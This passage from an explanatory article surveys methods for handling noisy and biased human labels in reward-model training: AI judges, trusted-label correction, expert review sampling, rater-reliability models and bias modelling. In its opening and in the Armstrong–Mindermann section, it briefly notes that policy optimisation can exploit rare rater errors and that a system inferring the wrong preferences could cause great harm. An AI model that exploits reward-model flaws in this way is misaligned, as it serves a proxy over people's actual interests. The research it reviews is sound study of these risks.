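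Rare errors are harder to catch. If raters are always wrong about a kind of comparison that makes up 0.1% of the data, 860 random checks have a 42% chance of including no comparisons of that kind. Optimising a policy against the reward model can make such comparisons common, so engineers would also need to check comparisons between the trained policy's responses.

An AI judge could check far more labels than an expert. Suppose it accepts a fraction s of correct items, a fraction f of wrong ones and a fraction q of all items. The share of correct items is then (q − f)/(s − f), which is Kearns's correction for random flips if s = 1 − η and f = η. But people have to check items to calibrate the judge, which means estimating s and f. Choi and colleagues tested this by having eight models judge one another's answers to exam questions. Calibrating a judge took fewer human checks than a direct audit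 in only 6 of 56 pairings on one test, and in none on another. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many human checks as a direct audit. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have been right about 81% of the time.

### Using trusted labels to correct the rest

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, an October paper from the group behind the optimal-transport filter described earlier, use a few trusted labels to repair a much larger noisy set. Their data consist of single responses marked good or bad. For each response x they estimate two flip rates: η₊(x), the chance that a good response gets a bad label, and η₋(x), the chance that a bad response gets a good one. If the observed label r is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

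(r − η₋) / (1 − η₊ − η₋).

A small network estimates the two rates. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels match the trusted labels on similar texts. The reward model then trains on a version of the flip-cancelling loss that allows both rates to vary. Pan and colleagues prove that the average of this loss equals the loss on clean labels if the estimated rates are right and always add up to less than 1.

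That condition is weaker than Massart's, because one of the error rates can exceed one half. Suppose raters approve 90% of good long responses and 70% of bad ones. Most labels on bad long responses are wrong, but the error rates of 0.1 and 0.7 add up to less than 1, so the correction still works. If raters approved every long response, the error rates would be 0 and 1. The labels would then carry no information about which long responses are good, and the learner would have to rely on the trusted labels alone.

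In the experiments, the team kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the others at rates derived from another model's predictions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.343 |
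| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.803 |

With a single flip rate for the whole dataset, the HelpSteer figure was only 0.100, so letting the rates vary accounted for a little under half of the gain. The group's earlier filter, which uses no trusted labels, reached 0.286. Using trusted labels improved on that, but not by a large margin.

The "clean" labels in this test were the datasets' original labels. If the original annotators shared a mistake, both the trusted set and the test set contained it, and CleanRM would have scored well by reproducing it. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to comparisons for future work.

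### Which labels an expert should check

Many annotation teams have two people label each item and send an expert only the items on which they disagree. This saves expert time, but the expert never sees the items that both people mislabel in the same way. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) instead choose items for the expert at random, with known probabilities. Items on which the two people disagree can have a high chance of review, but items on which they agree must have some chance too.

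Suppose both raters chose the longer response in 1,000 comparisons. An expert reviews a random 100 of them and overturns 30, so about 300 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, give or take 90. An expert who reviewed only comparisons on which the raters disagreed would have found none of these errors.

The full method also learns to predict the expert's label from the raters' labels and other information. For each reviewed item, it then computes

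prediction + (expert's label − prediction)/ρ,

where ρ is the item's chance of review. For other items it uses the prediction alone. The result is right on average even if the predictions are poor, because the reviewed items correct them. Good predictions make it more precise.

Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled for personal attacks. In the simulations, two coders tended to err on the same difficult items. An analysis that treated their majority label as correct produced 95% confidence intervals that never contained the true value, while the new method's intervals contained it 94–96% of the time. The method's typical error was 10–17% lower than when using the expert's labels alone, as long as the coders' labels were informative. The gain disappeared in the hardest simulation, where the coders' labels held almost no useful information.

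Their target was a logistic regression, which is also used to fit a linear reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The approach should therefore carry over to simple reward models, although they didn't test it on preferences. It can't correct the expert's own mistakes. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* switched their preference when the weaker document became the longer one. If that was a mistake, using those lawyers as adjudicators would build it into the corrected labels.

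### Learning from differences between raters

When no trusted answers exist, engineers can sometimes work out who is reliable from how raters disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for patient records, where several clinicians may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The computation alternates between two steps:

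1. Estimate the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to raters with lower estimated error rates.
2. Re-estimate each rater's error rates by comparing that rater's answers with those probabilities.

It can start from a simple majority vote and repeats until the estimates settle.

A simplified case with three raters shows why this is possible. Suppose they err independently on 10%, 20% and 40% of yes-or-no questions. Raters 1 and 2 will agree 74% of the time, raters 1 and 3 58%, and raters 2 and 3 56%. If a₁₂ is the agreement between raters 1 and 2, and so on, then

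(1 − 2η₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1) = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64,

so 1 − 2η₁ is 0.8 and η₁ is 10%. The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean that rater 1 is wrong 90% of the time, and the assumption that raters are usually right rules this out. Once the learner has the error rates, it can weight the votes. A rater with a 10% error rate outweighs five with 40%.

The calculation assumes that the raters make errors independently. If all three shared a misconception, they would agree more often and each would look more accurate than they are, as in the earlier estimates from agreement rates. In the framework of Chew and colleagues, Dawid and Skene's model describes errors that come from a rater's lasting tendencies, but not errors that everyone makes on a particular item.

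With only one label per comparison, as in most preference datasets, the learner has to pool comparisons. Horter and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 that lets the consistency of raters vary, including a method by Yamagata and colleagues that learns rewards and consistency together from pairwise preferences. In a model of this type, the chance that rater i prefers A to B is

σ(κᵢ[r(A) − r(B)]),

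where a larger κᵢ means a more consistent rater. Raters then needn't judge the same comparisons. This would suit the two people in the experiment with the bars, whose sensitivities differed by a factor of six. But all the raters share one reward function r, so any taste they have in common becomes part of it.

### PAC learning from a crowd

Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, prove guarantees for a crowd in which some raters are perfect and the rest may behave in any way. If 70% are perfect, a majority vote can label every example correctly with high probability, but the number of votes required per example grows with the dataset. By Hoeffding's inequality, 173 votes per example are enough to label all of 10,000 examples correctly with 99% probability; for a million examples, the figure is about 230. Awasthi and colleagues combine labelling with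 learning, so that the average number of labels per example stays constant and no rater labels more than one example.

This works efficiently for any class of rules that a learner can efficiently learn from correct labels. Parity is one such class, although nobody knows an efficient way to learn it when each label has an independent chance of being wrong. So knowing that some raters are perfect, and being able to ask several raters about the same example, can remove a computational obstacle as well as a statistical one.

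When fewer than half the raters are perfect, the learner also needs an expert to answer some comparisons. Suppose 40 of 100 raters are perfect and the group splits 55 to 45 on a comparison. The expert's answer shows which side was wrong, and the learner drops those raters. All 40 perfect raters remain, so they now make up at least 73% of the group. If a fraction α of raters are perfect, Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm needs at most 2/α expert answers, regardless of the dataset's size. For example, it needs at most 20 if a tenth of the raters are perfect.

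Their last result allows for imperfect raters, and no rater of open-ended text is perfect. Call raters good if they differ from the target on at most a fraction ε of examples, and bad if they differ on at least 4ε. Two good raters disagree at most 2ε of the time, while a good and a bad rater disagree at least 3ε of the time, so the learner can tell the groups apart if at least half the raters are good. But InstructGPT's contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. If all of them count as good and every pair disagrees that often, ε must be at least 13.7%, and a rater would have to be wrong on more than half of all comparisons to count as bad.

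Finding the good raters doesn't guarantee a good rule either. Awasthi and colleagues note that every rater could follow the same wrong function. If they all always prefer the longer response, for example, they never disagree, so a learner that consults the expert only about disputed comparisons would never do so.

### Modelling the bias

Engineers who know the form of a bias can include it in the model and leave it out of the reward. Suppose raters favour whichever response they see first. The model becomes

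P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + c·s),

where s is 1 if A came first and −1 if B did. If two equally good responses win 55% of the time when shown first, c is about 0.2. After training, engineers keep r and discard c. This is safe because the reward model scores a response without seeing where it appeared, and hardly anyone would argue that its position makes it better.

Applying the same approach to length adds a term b[ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)], but the learned reward r can also depend on length, so any amount of the length effect can move from b into r without changing the predicted labels. To determine b, engineers might assume that the true reward doesn't depend on length. Suppose the length effect estimated from the labels is 1 per unit of length, and 0.7 of this is a real preference. Removing the whole effect creates an error of 0.7 per unit, while leaving it alone creates an error of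 only 0.3. This may be why Bu and colleagues' attempts to reduce length bias, mentioned earlier, did so badly on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

Combining a bias model with trusted labels is more promising, because the trusted labels only have to estimate one number, the true value of an extra unit of length. About 400 trusted labels on pairs that differ by one unit of length but are otherwise equal would be enough to estimate it to within roughly 0.2. Learning a whole reward model from trusted labels would take far more.

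Horter and colleagues make a less specific assumption, that an AI model can recognise when a cognitive bias probably influenced a choice. For each comparison, a language model estimates D, the probability that the chosen response reflects a bias. The consistency parameter is then

κ = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose influence and k sets how sharply it does so. If a suspicious label gets κ = 0.1 and an unsuspicious one 0.9, their pushes on two equal scores are 0.05 and 0.45. Three biased labels together push with a force of 0.15, so a single correct label outweighs them.

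The estimate has to depend on the chosen response. A method that used only the question would reduce the weight of all four labels equally, and the three biased labels would still outweigh the other one three to one.

On their test of 29 biases, ordinary training on three biased labels for every correct one cut a language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 1.8%. The new method reached 67.6% at the same ratio, and 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one. Setting κ to a fixed value between 0.1 and 1, or to random values, did no better than ordinary training.

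The judge provided the information that made this possible. For the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method raised the trained model's accuracy by over 80 points compared with ordinary training. For four biases that the judge identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The method also needs some trusted labels, because the team used 20 labelled examples per bias to find the cases where the judge had the direction backwards. Every comparison also contained one answer known to be biased and one known to be correct, which real preference data don't provide.

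Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so when people make errors that psychologists have studied for decades, such as the conjunction fallacy in the Linda problem. The defence is weaker when a person values reassurance or detail, because a judge might classify that preference as a bias.

### Behaviour can't separate preferences from irrationality

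*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner can't work out people's biases from their behaviour without further assumptions, however much behaviour it observes. The paper describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

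For a rater who always chooses the longer response, at least three explanations fit:

- The rater values length and chooses well.
- The rater dislikes length and always chooses the worse option.
- The rater values nothing and chooses the longer response out of habit.

More observations won't help distinguish the three explanations, since they all predict the same choices. An AI system that picked the wrong one could do great harm by the person's own standards.

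Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, doesn't solve the problem. Explanations like "this person wants to do exactly what they do" take barely more information to write down than the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest available. A sensible account, with a list of biases and their strengths, is probably more complicated. This is a conjecture and can be doubted, because such an account might still be the shortest description of what people do. Even then, simplicity would hardly distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of any explanation.

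They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake. The learner cannot get these assumptions from any observation. They hope a few modest ones will be enough, and point out that people constantly judge one another's aims and errors and often agree.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two sets of modest assumptions. Both assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. One set adds that the person is close to optimal, and the other adds that the learner knows the person's true reward on some of the tasks. They simulated agents that moved around a grid towards rewards. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network learned how each agent planned, then inferred the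 agent's rewards.

Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but a neural network imitates planning imperfectly. The resulting errors outweighed the benefit, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. Shah and colleagues recommend combining learning with what psychologists know about human biases.

Knowing the reward on some tasks is much like having trusted labels on some comparisons. Engineers could include questions with known answers, measure the errors raters make on them, and apply the same correction to the other questions. This assumes that raters make the same kinds of errors on questions whose answers nobody can check. But a rater who ignores a confident tone when judging arithmetic might still be swayed by it when judging medical advice.

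### Better judgements at the source

All these methods correct labels after people have made them. Better working conditions could prevent some errors, and Horter and colleagues cite research showing that time pressure makes cognitive biases more likely. Experts can have these biases too. Physicians, for example, are known to fix on an initial diagnosis such as asthma and give too little weight to later signs of heart failure.

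In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured what AI assistance adds. They had online workers check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy, and compared the workers' verdicts with those of more careful human raters.

| Who judged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of about five people | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
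| AI, with unassisted people judging where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| AI, with assisted people judging where it was unsure | 91.3% |

If the workers' errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The majority was actually right 80.6% of the time, which suggests that the workers tended to make mistakes on the same sentences. The AI's errors followed a different pattern. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people therefore improved the result, although people were less accurate than the AI overall.

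When workers saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were right on up to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. But on sentences the AI had misjudged, they did significantly worse than workers without help. The assistance therefore introduces a new error that a majority vote won't remove, because everyone who sees the same wrong verdict is drawn towards the same mistake.

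Showing only search results and selected quotations avoided this problem. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and it didn't fall where the AI was wrong. Another version, which showed two AI arguments, one for each side, produced no measurable benefit or harm. That version was much simpler than Hilton and Irving's debate protocol.

The benefit of assistance didn't last. In a later round, workers from the same pool had more practice and reached 82.7% accuracy without help. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The 91.3% in the table also came from a later round than the 89.3%, so some of the difference may reflect practice. Combining the AI with practised, unassisted workers gave 90.3%.

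Jain and colleagues could measure this because factual claims have answers that a careful person can look up. If the careful raters shared a mistake, the study would have counted it as correct. This risk is greater for preferences, because there may be nothing to look up and engineers must decide whose considered judgement counts as the true preference.
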